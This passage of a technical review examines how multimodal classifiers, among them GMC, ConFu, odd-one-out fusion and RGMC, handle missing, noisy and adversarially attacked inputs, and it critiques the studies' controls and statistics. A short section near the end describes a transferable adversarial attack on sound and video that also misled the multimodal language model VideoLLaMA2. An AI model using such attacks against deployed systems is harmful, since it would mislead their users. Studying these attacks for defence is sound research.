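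The digit dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples. Poklukar and colleagues compared GMC with five other methods. Four (MVAE, MMVAE, Nexus and MUSE) are variational autoencoders, which learn embeddings by reconstructing their inputs. The fifth, MFM, merges separate factors from each modality. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when it receives a single modality. Guessing would give about 10%.

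| Method | Image only | Sound only | Trajectory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 77.94% | 61.75% | 10.03% |
| MMVAE | 94.63% | 69.43% | 95.33% |
| Nexus | 95.89% | 39.07% | 98.55% |
| MUSE | 79.37% | 41.39% | 89.49% |
| MFM | 34.66% | 10.07% | 25.61% |
| GMC | 99.75% | 93.04% | 99.96% |

With complete inputs, every method scored at least 99.8%, but this was almost guaranteed because the dataset treats the correct label as a fourth modality. The label also affects the other results, because GMC's image encoder learned to match an embedding computed partly from it. The training was therefore in effect supervised, although the paper calls it unsupervised. The ranking is still fair because the other methods had the label too, but a system that learns from unlabelled camera and microphone recordings might not reach 99.75%.

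The methods also differ in architecture and training objective, so the table cannot show how much of GMC's lead comes from the contrastive loss. Poklukar and colleagues attribute the lead to alignment, which they measured with a score from 0 to 1 for how well two sets of embeddings overlap. GMC scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on every modality, while most of the other methods' scores outside the label modality were close to 0. Yet Nexus reached 95.89% accuracy from images and 98.55% from trajectories with alignment scores of 0.00 and 0.08. To be classified correctly, the embedding of a partial input only has to fall on the correct side of the classifier's boundaries, and it can do so without being near the embedding of the complete input.

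An experiment by Poklukar and colleagues that changed only the loss supports the same conclusion. When they used only complete examples as negatives, the alignment score fell from 0.87 to 0.27 for sound and from 1.00 to 0.24 for labels, but no accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. Both versions still pulled each partial embedding towards its complete counterpart, so the result is weak evidence about a model without any contrastive loss.

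### Sentiment in video clips

CMU-MOSEI, a harder test, consists of YouTube clips of people expressing opinions, with text, sound and video. The task is to tell positive from negative sentiment. Poklukar and colleagues started from the Multimodal Transformer, an existing fused classifier, and used most of its network as GMC's encoder for complete inputs. With all three inputs, GMC was slightly less accurate than the original (79.7% against 80.8%). With only one input, it was far more accurate: 77.9% against 66.5% from text, 65.6% against 53.2% from sound, and 65.0% against 44.3% from video.

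This comparison changes at least two components. GMC adds the contrastive loss and a small encoder for each modality, whereas the original model has to run its fusion network on an incomplete clip. A fairer control would train the same extra encoders on single inputs with an ordinary classification loss. On CMU-MOSI, a similar dataset with only 1,513 training clips, the gain was 6 points from text and 0.4 points from video, with a lower F1 score for video. Poklukar and colleagues suspect that so few clips do not provide enough good contrastive pairs.

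Oh, So and colleagues (2022), in *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning*, extended GMC with artificial embeddings that lie between two modalities. For embeddings a and b of length 1, separated by an angle θ, the mixture is

m = a · sin(λθ)/sin θ + b · sin((1 − λ)θ)/sin θ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixture also has length 1 and lies on the arc between a and b. Training aligns it with the complete embedding, as it does for single modalities.

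Both models use GMC, so the small difference between them shows the effect of the mixing term. Accuracy on CMU-MOSEI rose by 0.1 to 0.8 points for six of the seven possible sets of inputs and fell by 0.5 points for video alone. GMC's accuracy on the same dataset varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In the same results, adding video to text lowered GMC's score from 78.5% to 77.0%. GMC has no encoder for pairs of inputs, and its loss never aligns a pair with the complete set. Mixing raised the score for text and video to 77.8%, still below the 78.9% for text alone.

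### Contrastive and reconstructive pretraining

GMC is designed to keep each partial embedding close to the complete one. A more common approach is to pretrain on unlabelled data with several modalities and then train a classifier on a smaller labelled set. McKinzie and colleagues tested how well this works when the modalities differ between training and use. They compared contrastive pretraining to masked autoencoding, in which a model learns by filling in hidden parts of its input.

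The table gives results for models tested with one or more modalities missing. AudioSet clips have sound, video and a title, and the task is to recognise 527 types of sound. Kinetics-400 clips have sound and video, and the task is to recognise 400 human actions. A linear probe trains only a linear classifier, whereas fine-tuning also trains the encoders. In each cell, the first number is the average over the possible removals and the second is the worst case.

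| Pretraining and classifier | AudioSet | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, linear probe | 29.6 / 24.0 | 34.4 / 18.5 |
| Contrastive, fine-tuned | 31.2 / 23.6 | 29.1 / 11.1 |
| Masked autoencoder, linear probe | 17.2 / 7.7 | 19.6 / 11.0 |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 21.4 / 10.0 | 40.2 / 17.1 |

Contrastive pretraining does clearly better on AudioSet. On Kinetics-400, the fine-tuned masked autoencoder has the best average, and fine-tuning makes the contrastive model worse. McKinzie and colleagues suggest that training on a subset of the modalities can damage what the encoders had already learned. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Kinetics-400 models that lose an input at test time had both inputs during fine-tuning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the contrastive model started from CLIP's weights and trained for 32 rounds,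 while the masked autoencoder trained for 256 and has a final layer shared by all modalities.

The advantage of contrastive pretraining is clearest when none of the test modalities appear in the labelled data, for example when a classifier trained on sound receives only video. On AudioSet, the fine-tuned contrastive model averaged 15.1 in such cases, compared with 1.1 for the masked autoencoder. The masked autoencoder lacks a shared space for the modalities, so its classifier can make little use of features from a modality it wasn't trained on.

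McKinzie and colleagues propose self-distillation and weight averaging. In self-distillation, the model uses the modalities in the labelled data to make a prediction for an unlabelled clip, then learns to make the same prediction from the clip's other modalities. Weight averaging combines the resulting weights (75%) with those of the linear-probe model (25%). Together, the two methods raised the average for entirely different modalities from 15.1 to 26.3, but the average for missing modalities only from 31.2 to 31.3. Self-distillation trains the model on modalities that the labelled data lack, so it does little for a model that was trained on all the modalities and then has to work without some of them.

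### Dependence on the missing input

A classifier that loses an input can perform worse than one trained without that input. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained nine classifiers on each of three text-and-image datasets, giving 27 settings. The tasks were to detect hateful memes, classify medical X-rays with accompanying text (IU-XRay), and judge whether a picture supports a sentence (SNLI-VE). They also trained a text-only version of each classifier, with the same architecture but an empty input in place of the image.

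When the image was missing, the model trained on both inputs scored below the text-only version in all 27 settings. The shortfall averaged 3.31 F1 points and reached 15.50 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100). Removing the image lowered the score of the model trained on both inputs by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the image carries information. The shortfall against the text-only version is better evidence of a fault in the model because both receive the same text.

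The size of the effect depends on the design. In cross-attention, each modality's features determine which features of the other modality the network uses. The CLIP-based models in the study simply average or concatenate the embeddings from the two encoders before classifying them. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Model | Drop when the image is removed | Shortfall against text-only version |
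|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, RoBERTa and ResNet-50 encoders | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Gating, same encoders | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Cross-attention, same encoders | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Cross-attention, Qwen and OpenCLIP encoders | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| CLIP encoders, averaged or concatenated | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The first three rows differ only in how they merge the modalities, so cross-attention itself seems to increase the dependence. But with newer encoders, cross-attention does almost as well as the CLIP models, so the drop can be small even when the two encoders are not aligned. OpenCLIP's image encoder was also trained contrastively, so changing the encoders may bring some of the same benefit. The study includes no comparison that adds or removes only a contrastive loss.

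The CLIP models also gained little from images in the first place, at most 0.45 points over the text-only version in any of their six settings, while all three RoBERTa models gained more than 4 points on SNLI-VE. Even so, the CLIP models lost more when images were missing than they had gained from adding them. On SNLI-VE, the concatenating CLIP model gained 0.04 points from images and lost 5.28 when they were missing.

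SNLI-VE accounts for most of the large shortfalls. The wording of its sentences can reveal the answer without the picture, which helps text-only models. Sui and colleagues report that the effect also appears in datasets without this flaw.

### Correcting a trained model

Sui and colleagues looked for the dependence in the models' weights. A layer's weight matrix responds most strongly to certain directions in its input. They measured the angle between each model's directions and those of its text-only version, and found that larger angles went with larger drops (a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences between model families). The angles were largest in the layers where the modalities interact. In the cross-attention model with the largest drop, the average angle was 16° in one such layer and 2° in the final classifier.

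Their correction, Geodesic Unlearning, changes a single layer of the trained model:

1. Choose the layer that combines a large angle with a large difference between the embeddings of correctly and wrongly classified examples.
2. Split its weight matrix into a main part UΣVᵀ and a remainder R, where the columns of V are the main input directions, those of U the matching output directions, and Σ holds their strengths.
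3. Rotate V towards the corresponding directions in the text-only model, by a fraction η of the way along the shortest path.
4. Put the matrix back together as W′ = R + UΣV(η)ᵀ.

On SNLI-VE, the correction raised the cross-attention model's text-only score from 66.35 to 74.41 and lowered its score with both inputs by only 0.11. The text-only version still scored higher, at 81.85. The correction added 3.25 points on hateful memes and 1.41 on IU-XRay, where the edited model slightly surpassed the text-only version. Across the CLIP models, it added 1.2 points on SNLI-VE. It had almost no effect on BLIP-2, a vision-language model whose dependence may be spread over many layers.

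Sui and colleagues got better results against missing images with a more obvious remedy, retraining the models from scratch on both complete examples and examples without the image. On SNLI-VE, this raised the cross-attention model's text-only score by 13.57 points, compared with 8.06 for Geodesic Unlearning, and BLIP-2's by 4.41 points, compared with 0.01. Retraining lowered scores with both inputs by 0.5 to 1.4 points and took somewhat more computing time. The result makes the missing control in the GMC experiments more important. GMC also trains on single inputs, so some of its advantage over the Multimodal Transformer may come from that rather than from the contrastive loss.

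### Noise in the sound

A noisy input is harder to handle than a missing one because the model still receives an embedding for it, which may be misleading. In *InstMoE*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested a fused sentiment classifier that combines five small networks, called experts. Three process text, sound and video separately, one combines text with sound, and one combines text with video. Another network, the router, sets the weight of each expert for each clip.

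The alignment term in this model is ordinary InfoNCE. It matches text with sound and text with video, in both directions, and averages the four losses. Unlike GMC, it uses no embedding of the complete input and does not compare sound with video directly. It uses projected copies of the embeddings, while the experts use the originals, so it affects the classifier only through the encoders.

Hu and colleagues trained the model with and without this term, then changed the pitch or speed of the sound or added noise. Consistency is the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. CH-SIMS v2 is a dataset of Chinese video clips.

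| Dataset and training | Pitch | Speed | Noise | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, no alignment | 74.2 | 71.5 | 69.8 | −6.7 |
| CMU-MOSEI, alignment | 85.4 | 86.2 | 83.8 | −1.7 |
| CH-SIMS v2, no alignment | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.2 | −5.4 |
| CH-SIMS v2, alignment | 85.1 | 83.7 | 82.4 | −2.1 |

This experiment isolates the contrastive term, and none of the training clips had these changes. A second test suggests how the term helps. Hu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the speaker from the embeddings. With alignment, their accuracy on CMU-MOSEI fell from 90% to 69%, while accuracy on sentiment fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This fits Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem that contrastive training removes detail the modalities do not share, although much of the speaker's identity clearly remained.

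The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper does not state how strongly the sound was altered, and a model that relied less on sound would also be more consistent. The CH-SIMS v2 figures are also hard to reconcile. Without alignment, about 26% of predictions changed, but accuracy fell by only 5.4 points. If these were predictions of positive or negative sentiment, roughly two thirds of the model's original errors would have had to become correct, so consistency may refer to a finer scale. The caption for a related experiment on the router describes the reported values as "preliminary placeholders".

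### Noise in the image

Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, put noise in the stronger of two inputs. Their method, ConFu, combines pairwise InfoNCE losses with a second set of losses that align the merged embedding of two modalities with the third:

L = (1 − λ) L_pair + λ L_fused

With λ at 0.5, both parts have equal weight. After training on about 150,000 sets of bird images, sounds and descriptions, the model classifies a video by combining its image and sound embeddings and choosing the species whose description is closest to the merged embedding.

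Koutoupis and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images at test time only. Their comparison includes Symile, TRIANGLE and GRAM, three contrastive methods that score all three embeddings together, and a model trained with pairwise losses alone. The table gives accuracy on 60 species. A lower signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), means a noisier image.

| Method and inputs | No added noise | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
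|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFu, image and sound | 71.4% | 45.4% | 33.1% | 30.2% |
| Symile, image and sound | 60.2% | 40.9% | 27.9% | 21.2% |
| TRIANGLE, image and sound | 64.1% | 26.5% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| GRAM, image and sound | 56.9% | 25.9% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Pairwise losses, image only | 69.0% | 35.4% | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Pairwise losses, sound only | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |

At every noise level, ConFu is the most accurate of the methods that use the image, but it still loses 26 points at the mildest level. Symile starts from a lower accuracy and loses 19 points. TRIANGLE and GRAM use both inputs and a contrastive loss, but under noise they are less accurate than the pairwise model with the image alone.

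Unlike the pairwise model, ConFu receives the sound as well as the image and has a network that merges them. The comparison between the two models therefore does not show how much of ConFu's advantage comes from its fused loss and how much from having a second input. A baseline that averaged the pairwise model's image and sound embeddings, as McKinzie and colleagues do with theirs, would give that model both inputs.

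Noise in the sound had almost no effect on ConFu, partly because it relies mostly on the image. With the sound at 10 dB, ConFu's accuracy was 71.2%, while the pairwise model's accuracy from sound alone fell from 31.1% to 26.0%. With the sound intact and the image at 10 dB, ConFu's accuracy was 30.2%, slightly below the pairwise model's 31.1% from intact sound alone, so the noisy image was hurting accuracy more than helping it.

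## Attacks on one or both inputs of a fused classifier

In ordinary fused classifiers, the intact inputs rarely compensate when an attacker changes one input. Yang and colleagues trained three-input models on clean data, then attacked one input at a time with ten-step PGD. One of their datasets, EPIC-Kitchens, contains first-person kitchen videos, with frames, motion and sound as the inputs. A model that concatenated the three embeddings classified the action correctly in 30.2% of clean clips and 0.0% of attacked clips, whichever input was attacked. Models that used only the two intact inputs scored between 21.9% and 25.6%.

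The attacker does not need access to the fused model. Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations against single-input classifiers, then gave the fused model the perturbed input together with the two intact ones. The fused model's accuracy was still below 0.5%.

*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021) found the same weakness in a classifier with two inputs, which names the instrument in a music video from six seconds of sound and one frame. Attacking the sound with PGD reduced its accuracy from 88.46% to 13.46%, although a separate model given only the intact frame scored 81.73%. The fusion method made some difference. When both inputs were attacked with FGSM, a model that concatenated the embeddings kept 15.38% accuracy and one that added them kept 3.85%. The test set had only 104 videos, so these scores represent 16 and 4 correct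 answers. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between sound and video during fusion weakens a model.

### A contrastive classifier under absence, noise and attack

None of these models used a contrastive loss. GMC, a contrastive method developed by Poklukar and colleagues, keeps most of its accuracy when an input is missing. In a master's thesis, Fernandes tested whether it also resists attacks on an input. Two of GMC's developers supervised the thesis.

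Fernandes used only the images and pen trajectories from the handwritten-digit dataset used in the GMC experiments. Each model first learned embeddings without labels. Fernandes then froze the model, trained a classifier on the embeddings, and tested the model and classifier together with one input missing, noisy or attacked. The results are averages over ten training runs.

The table compares GMC with two of the seven autoencoders in the thesis. CMVAE adds the embeddings of the two inputs, passes the sum through a shared encoder, and learns by reconstructing the inputs. CMDVAE has the same architecture but learns to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones. All input values range from 0 to 1 before perturbation, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

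| Test condition | GMC | CMVAE | CMDVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs intact | 98.44% | 99.62% | 99.76% |
| No image | 96.11% | 21.08% | 29.07% |
| No trajectory | 95.62% | 85.34% | 98.65% |
| Noisy image, σ = 1 | 73.78% | 16.77% | 57.55% |
| Noisy trajectory, σ = 1 | 38.91% | 97.17% | 99.13% |
| FGSM on image, ε = 0.2 | 20.63% | 1.38% | 54.55% |
| FGSM on trajectory, ε = 0.2 | 6.11% | 50.81% | 79.17% |

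GMC does far better when the image is missing and far worse when the trajectory is noisy or attacked. Deleting the noisy trajectory would have raised its accuracy from 38.91% to 95.62%. When both inputs are present, GMC uses its encoder for complete inputs, which is not trained to disregard a false trajectory because the loss never compares an intact example with a version in which one input is wrong.

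The autoencoders are robust to a false trajectory largely because they make little use of the trajectory, as shown by CMDVAE's score of 29.07% without the image. Training on noise is not the main reason, since CMVAE was trained without it and still scored 97.17% with a noisy trajectory.

Noise training helps when the perturbation affects an input the model needs. With a noisy image, CMDVAE scored 57.55%, while CMVAE, which differs only in lacking that training, scored 16.77%. The average over the noisy-image and noisy-trajectory tests is 56% for GMC, 57% for CMVAE and 78% for CMDVAE. GMC and CMVAE are vulnerable to noise in different inputs, but GMC is no more resistant to strong noise overall.

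Fernandes also added noise training to GMC itself. The resulting model, GMCWD, has an extra decoder that reconstructs the clean inputs, and its loss is the sum of GMC's loss and the reconstruction error. GMCWD's accuracy was 57.12% with a noisy trajectory, compared with 38.91% for GMC, and 89.72% with a noisy image, compared with 73.78%. It was also more robust to small attacks, scoring 74.38% under FGSM on the trajectory at ε = 0.035, compared with 48.99% for GMC. At ε = 0.2 the benefit was gone, and GMCWD scored 1.29%. When the image was missing, it scored 85.68%, about ten points below GMC, so the reconstruction term made the single-input embeddings less useful.

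A budget of 0.2 equals 51/255, and Fernandes notes that many of the perturbations become clearly visible at this size. A budget of 0.035, about 9/255, is closer to the usual budget for small images. GMC kept 91.81% accuracy under an FGSM attack on the image with this smaller budget, so at ordinary budgets it is vulnerable mostly to attacks on the trajectory.

The thesis also reports results under ten-step PGD, but the budgets for PGD and FGSM do not seem comparable. When the image was attacked at a stated budget of ε = 0.2, CMDVAE scored 54.55% under FGSM and 91.96% under PGD. Ten steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the PGD attack was probably too weak or used less than the full budget. It still reduced GMC to 0.55% when it targeted the trajectory at ε = 0.2. GMC is therefore clearly vulnerable, but the autoencoders' advantage may be smaller than it appears from the tables.

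### Does the simpler input cause the weakness?

Fernandes suggests that aligning the modalities makes GMC vulnerable through the simpler one, here the pen trajectory. This may be because the loss pulls the embedding of the complete input towards the trajectory's embedding as strongly as towards the image's. That could train the encoder for complete inputs to use the trajectory even where the image would be enough. The thesis does not test this mechanism, but its second dataset can be used to check Fernandes's explanation.

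MNIST-SVHN pairs a handwritten digit with a photograph of the same digit on a house number. The handwritten digit is clearly the simpler input. These are GMC's results when one of the two is missing or perturbed:

| Change | Handwritten digit | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 73.71% | 95.89% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 57.96% | 86.09% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.075 | 71.17% | 13.98% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 82.01% | 12.33% |

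Random noise does more harm when added to the simpler input, the handwritten digit, as Fernandes's explanation predicts. Simplicity does not explain the weakness to attacks, however, because attacks do far more harm on the more complex input, the photograph of a house number. GMC classifies the handwritten digit alone with 95.89% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 12.33% when it receives both inputs and the photograph is attacked.

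According to the thesis's conclusion, GMC is weakest against attacks on the input that the autoencoders depend on least, and the results on both datasets fit this pattern. The multimodal autoencoders scored at most 30.50% without the handwritten digit, while most scored about 98% without the house number. But the pattern reflects the autoencoders as much as GMC, because an attack on an input that a model mostly ignores will look harmless compared with the same attack on a model that uses both inputs.

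Training settings also had a large effect. Fernandes tested DGMC, a variant of GMCWD with more decoders, with the reconstruction weight raised from 0.4 to 0.5 for the handwritten digit and lowered from 0.1 to 0.05 for the photograph. Under PGD on the photograph at ε = 0.2, this change increased accuracy from 12.04% to 68.72%, with a standard deviation across runs of about 14 points for either setting. Ranking methods on a single choice of settings is therefore risky.

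### Odd-one-out fusion

GMC would have performed much better with a way to identify which input to discard. Yang and colleagues built a fused classifier with a detector meant to identify the attacked input. The detector compares the embeddings of k inputs and outputs k + 1 probabilities. Each oᵢ is the probability that input i is the attacked one, and the last is the probability that all the inputs are intact.

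The classifier also contains k + 1 small fusion networks. The network eᵢ combines every embedding except that of input i, and the last one combines all of them. The merged embedding is the weighted sum

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁

Suppose a car has a camera, a laser scanner and a stereo depth map, and the detector gives a 90% probability that someone has attacked the camera image. The output of the network that combines only the laser and stereo embeddings then gets 90% of the weight in the result.

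Training starts from an ordinary fused classifier whose encoders stay fixed:

1. Take a clean example and attack each of its inputs in turn, using gradients through the whole model, including the detector.
2. Train the detector to identify the attacked input, or to report that there is none.
3. Train the fusion networks to predict the correct label from the clean example and from each attacked version.

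Yang and colleagues tested the method on kitchen actions, object detection for driving (KITTI) and sentiment in film reviews (CMU-MOSI). They used ten-step PGD with full knowledge of the defence, except that the attack on text replaced one word per sentence. They also trained gated fusion, an earlier method that learns a weight for each input, on attacked examples. The last column shows the scores of a model that never receives the attacked input, which are the scores a perfect detector would achieve. Scores are percentage accuracy for actions and for positive or negative sentiment, and average precision for cars.

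| Task and attacked input | Concatenation | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Intact inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Actions, motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Actions, sound | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars, camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, laser depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
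| Sentiment, sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Sentiment, video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Sentiment, text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Odd-one-out fusion recovers most of the performance that a perfect detector could. On unattacked data, it scored slightly higher than concatenation for actions and sentiment, and about three points lower for cars. Keeping the encoders fixed reduces computing time. Only 3.3% of the parameters needed training on attacked data for KITTI, but about 65% did for the kitchen videos.

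Yang and colleagues replaced the detector with a random one to separate the detector's effect from that of the training. Accuracy on kitchen actions under attack fell back to 0.0%, and precision for cars fell to between 1.1 and 17.9. But on sentiment, the model still scored 63.0% when the text was attacked and 74.5% when the sound was attacked. Most of the gain on the sentiment dataset therefore comes from training the fusion network on attacked examples.

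Another detector used "aligned features", meaning that it compared the predictions of separate single-input models, such as class scores or box coordinates, rather than their embeddings. It identified attacks on the motion input 41.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the detector that used unaligned embeddings, and did worse on all three datasets. The comparison did not involve contrastive training, but it suggests that a detector needs details that are lost when each input is reduced to what it shares with the others. A contrastive loss removes some of the same details.

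The method relies on a majority of the inputs being intact. With three inputs, two intact ones can agree against the third. With only two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which input was perturbed. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several inputs at once to future work.

### RGMC and the effect of a larger budget

Fernandes nevertheless combined the idea with GMC for two inputs, in a model called RGMC. If I stands for the image and T for the trajectory, its output is

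z = o₀·z_IT + o_T·z_I + o_I·z_T

where z_IT is the complete embedding, z_I and z_T are the single-input embeddings, o₀ is the detector's estimate that both inputs are intact, and o_I and o_T are its estimates that the image or the trajectory is the attacked one. When the detector blames the trajectory, the image embedding dominates. This is a sensible use of contrastive alignment, because GMC has already trained z_I to be an acceptable substitute for z_IT.

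RGMC's detector was trained on FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1. With only two inputs, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one was attacked, so the detector probably has to recognise traces of the attack. The next table shows accuracy under FGSM attacks on the trajectory.

| Budget ε | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMC | 84.02% | 48.99% | 19.22% | 9.40% | 6.11% |
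| RGMC | 84.40% | 74.25% | 85.60% | 93.25% | 94.65% |

RGMC does worst at ε = 0.035 and then improves as the attack grows. Fernandes attributes this to the detector, which detects perturbations more easily when they are near or above its training budget. A weak perturbation can damage the complete embedding without triggering the detector, whereas a strong one triggers it and the model falls back on the image. RGMC's 94.65% at the largest budget fits this account, since it is close to the 96.03% it scores with no trajectory. The detector also responded to random noise, on which it had not been trained, with RGMC scoring 82.29% under trajectory noise at σ = 1.

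True robust accuracy cannot rise with the attacker's budget, because an attacker who may change each value by 0.2 may also change it by only 0.035. RGMC's rising accuracy therefore does not mean that it is safer against a more powerful attacker. Under PGD attacks on the trajectory, RGMC scored 37.63% or 31.88% at ε = 0.1, depending on the step size, and up to 80.43% at ε = 0.3. The perturbations that reduced it to 31.88% were also available at ε = 0.3, so its robust accuracy there is at most 31.88%. PGD failed to find them at the larger budget, a failure that often accompanies gradient masking.

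The choice of training runs also makes these results less certain. RGMC used random seeds 38 to 47 on this dataset, while every other model used 0 to 9. Fernandes mentions that some GMC and RGMC runs failed to converge. If seeds 38 to 47 replaced failed runs, the averages overstate how reliably RGMC trains. On MNIST-SVHN, where RGMC used seeds 0 to 9, its accuracy under PGD on the house number at ε = 0.3 was 52.02%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Fernandes suspects that a single bad run caused much of the spread and proposes training the encoders and the detector in separate stages, as Yang and colleagues do.

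### Raising or lowering the similarity of sound and video

GMC differs from the autoencoders in so many ways that Fernandes's experiments cannot isolate the effect of alignment. Tian and Xu come closer, because they changed one term in the loss of a single classifier. Let a be the sound embedding and v the video embedding of the same clip. Their two versions of the loss are

L_raise = L_class + 1 − cos(a, v)

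L_lower = L_class + cos(a, v)

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss. The argument for raising similarity is that it closes the modality gap, so that clips of one class lie closer together and an attacker has to move an embedding further to reach another class. Tian and Xu favour lowering it. They argue that forcing sound and video to match discards information that only one of them carries, whereas keeping them apart leaves two compact and separate sets of features.

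The training datasets are MIT-MUSIC, which contains videos of musical instruments, and AVE, which contains 4,143 clips of everyday events. The attack is FGSM at ε = 0.06.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, no similarity term | 88.46% | 51.92% | 45.19% | 15.38% |
| MIT-MUSIC, similarity raised | 89.42% | 52.88% | 45.19% | 31.73% |
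| MIT-MUSIC, similarity lowered | 91.35% | 70.19% | 46.15% | 36.54% |
| AVE, no similarity term | 70.40% | 40.55% | 24.88% | 8.71% |
| AVE, similarity raised | 71.64% | 35.82% | 25.62% | 16.42% |
| AVE, similarity lowered | 70.90% | 57.21% | 25.37% | 21.39% |

Raising the similarity roughly doubled accuracy when Tian and Xu attacked both inputs but hardly helped when they attacked one. On MIT-MUSIC, the classifier got only one more video right out of 104 when sound was attacked, and on AVE accuracy fell by almost five points. If the redundancy claim were right, the opposite should have happened, because an intact second input should be most useful when the attacker can reach only the first. Lowering the similarity helped more in nearly every case.

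The similarity term has no negatives, so the experiment does not test InfoNCE. A model could satisfy this term by giving all its embeddings nearly the same direction, and only the classification loss prevents that. Adding negatives might preserve more of the useful differences between clips.

FGSM is also a weak attack. Tian and Xu repeated most of the comparison with the momentum iterative method (MIM), which takes ten steps and carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Here they tested lowered similarity only in combination with a second defence, a memory bank. This stores the embeddings of clean training clips and replaces each new embedding with an average of itself and a reconstruction from a few stored ones. These are the results on MIT-MUSIC and on Kinetics-Sounds, a larger set of human actions:

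| Dataset and training | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, similarity raised | 25.00% | 31.73% | 15.38% |
| MIT-MUSIC, lowered, with memory bank | 64.42% | 27.88% | 18.27% |
| Kinetics-Sounds, similarity raised | 17.65% | 18.78% | 13.89% |
| Kinetics-Sounds, lowered, with memory bank | 44.72% | 16.04% | 9.99% |

Under the stronger attack, the model with lowered similarity keeps a large advantage only when the attacker changes the sound alone. The model with raised similarity does slightly better against attacks on video, and on Kinetics-Sounds it also does better against attacks on both inputs.

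### Reliance on one input as a false sign of robustness

A model may have a large advantage against attacks on a single input because it uses the intact input well, or because it depends so little on the attacked one that changing it has no effect. Tian and Xu illustrate the second possibility with a model that never receives sound. Attacks on sound leave its accuracy on MIT-MUSIC unchanged at 81.73%, so it appears perfectly robust to them.

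A defence can make a classifier robust to attacks on one input by making it rely on the other. Tian and Xu tested PCL, an existing method that pulls the embeddings of each class together. On Kinetics-Sounds, an FGSM attack on the sound lowered its accuracy only from 64.50% to 63.43%, but its clean accuracy was eight points below that of the undefended model and slightly below that of a model given only video. The PCL model was classifying mainly from video, yet it would look good in a comparison that averaged accuracy over the attacks.

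To discourage this, Tian and Xu proposed a measure called relative improvement (RI), which includes clean accuracy:

RI = (clean + attacked)_defence − (clean + attacked)_undefended

Attacked accuracy here is the mean accuracy over attacks on sound, on video and on both. On MIT-MUSIC under FGSM, the video-only model has a clean accuracy of 81.73% and an attacked accuracy of 34.94%, which add up to 116.67. The undefended model has 88.46% and 37.50%, which add up to 125.96. The video-only model's RI is the difference between these totals, −9.29, while lowering the similarity gives an RI of +16.35.

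The penalty works only if the loss in clean accuracy outweighs the gain under attack. Under MIM, the undefended model's mean attacked accuracy drops to 12.18%. The video-only model gets an RI of +16.03, which ranks it above the model trained to raise similarity, which uses both inputs and gets +12.84.

Removing each input in turn is a more direct check of how much a classifier depends on it. In Fernandes's results, CMDVAE scores 79.17% under FGSM on the trajectory but 29.07% without the image, so the first score may reflect reliance on the image more than robustness to the attack. The lowest accuracy over the attacked inputs is also harder to inflate than the average. For the video-only model on MIT-MUSIC, that lowest accuracy is 11.54% under both FGSM and MIM.

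Tian and Xu's defended model still uses sound. With lowered similarity, its clean accuracy on MIT-MUSIC is almost ten points higher than with video alone, and it still scores 46.15% when FGSM perturbs the video. But the defence improves accuracy almost only under attacks on sound, so the model may rely more on video than the undefended one does. Testing it with each input missing would help to settle this.

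### Adversarial training for sound and video

None of this shows how rearranging the embeddings compares with training the whole model on attacked clips. Yang and colleagues avoided such training because it takes a lot of computation for large multimodal models and tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, developed a version that needs less computation and tested it on Kinetics-Sounds.

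In an early experiment with four attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that the ones that transferred better to other models also left the sound and video embeddings less similar. They therefore added a term to the attacker's objective that lowers this similarity. Another term directs the perturbation at features that stay constant over time, such as those of an instrument that is visible throughout a clip. The combined attack succeeded in 95.2% of cases on average across eight models, although the attacker had access to only one of them. A variant computed on several classifiers also misled VideoLLaMA2, a language model that accepts video and sound, on 74 of 100 clips, compared with 41 for the best existing attack.

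The defence trains the classifier on these attacks, with a shortcut to save time:

1. Cut each clip into segments and sample some of the frames and sound in each segment.
2. Compute one perturbation per segment from the samples.
3. Apply it to the whole segment and train the classifier on the result.
4. Vary the difficulty in cycles, by changing the share of the clip used, the number of attack steps, and the share of neurons switched off in the fusion layer.

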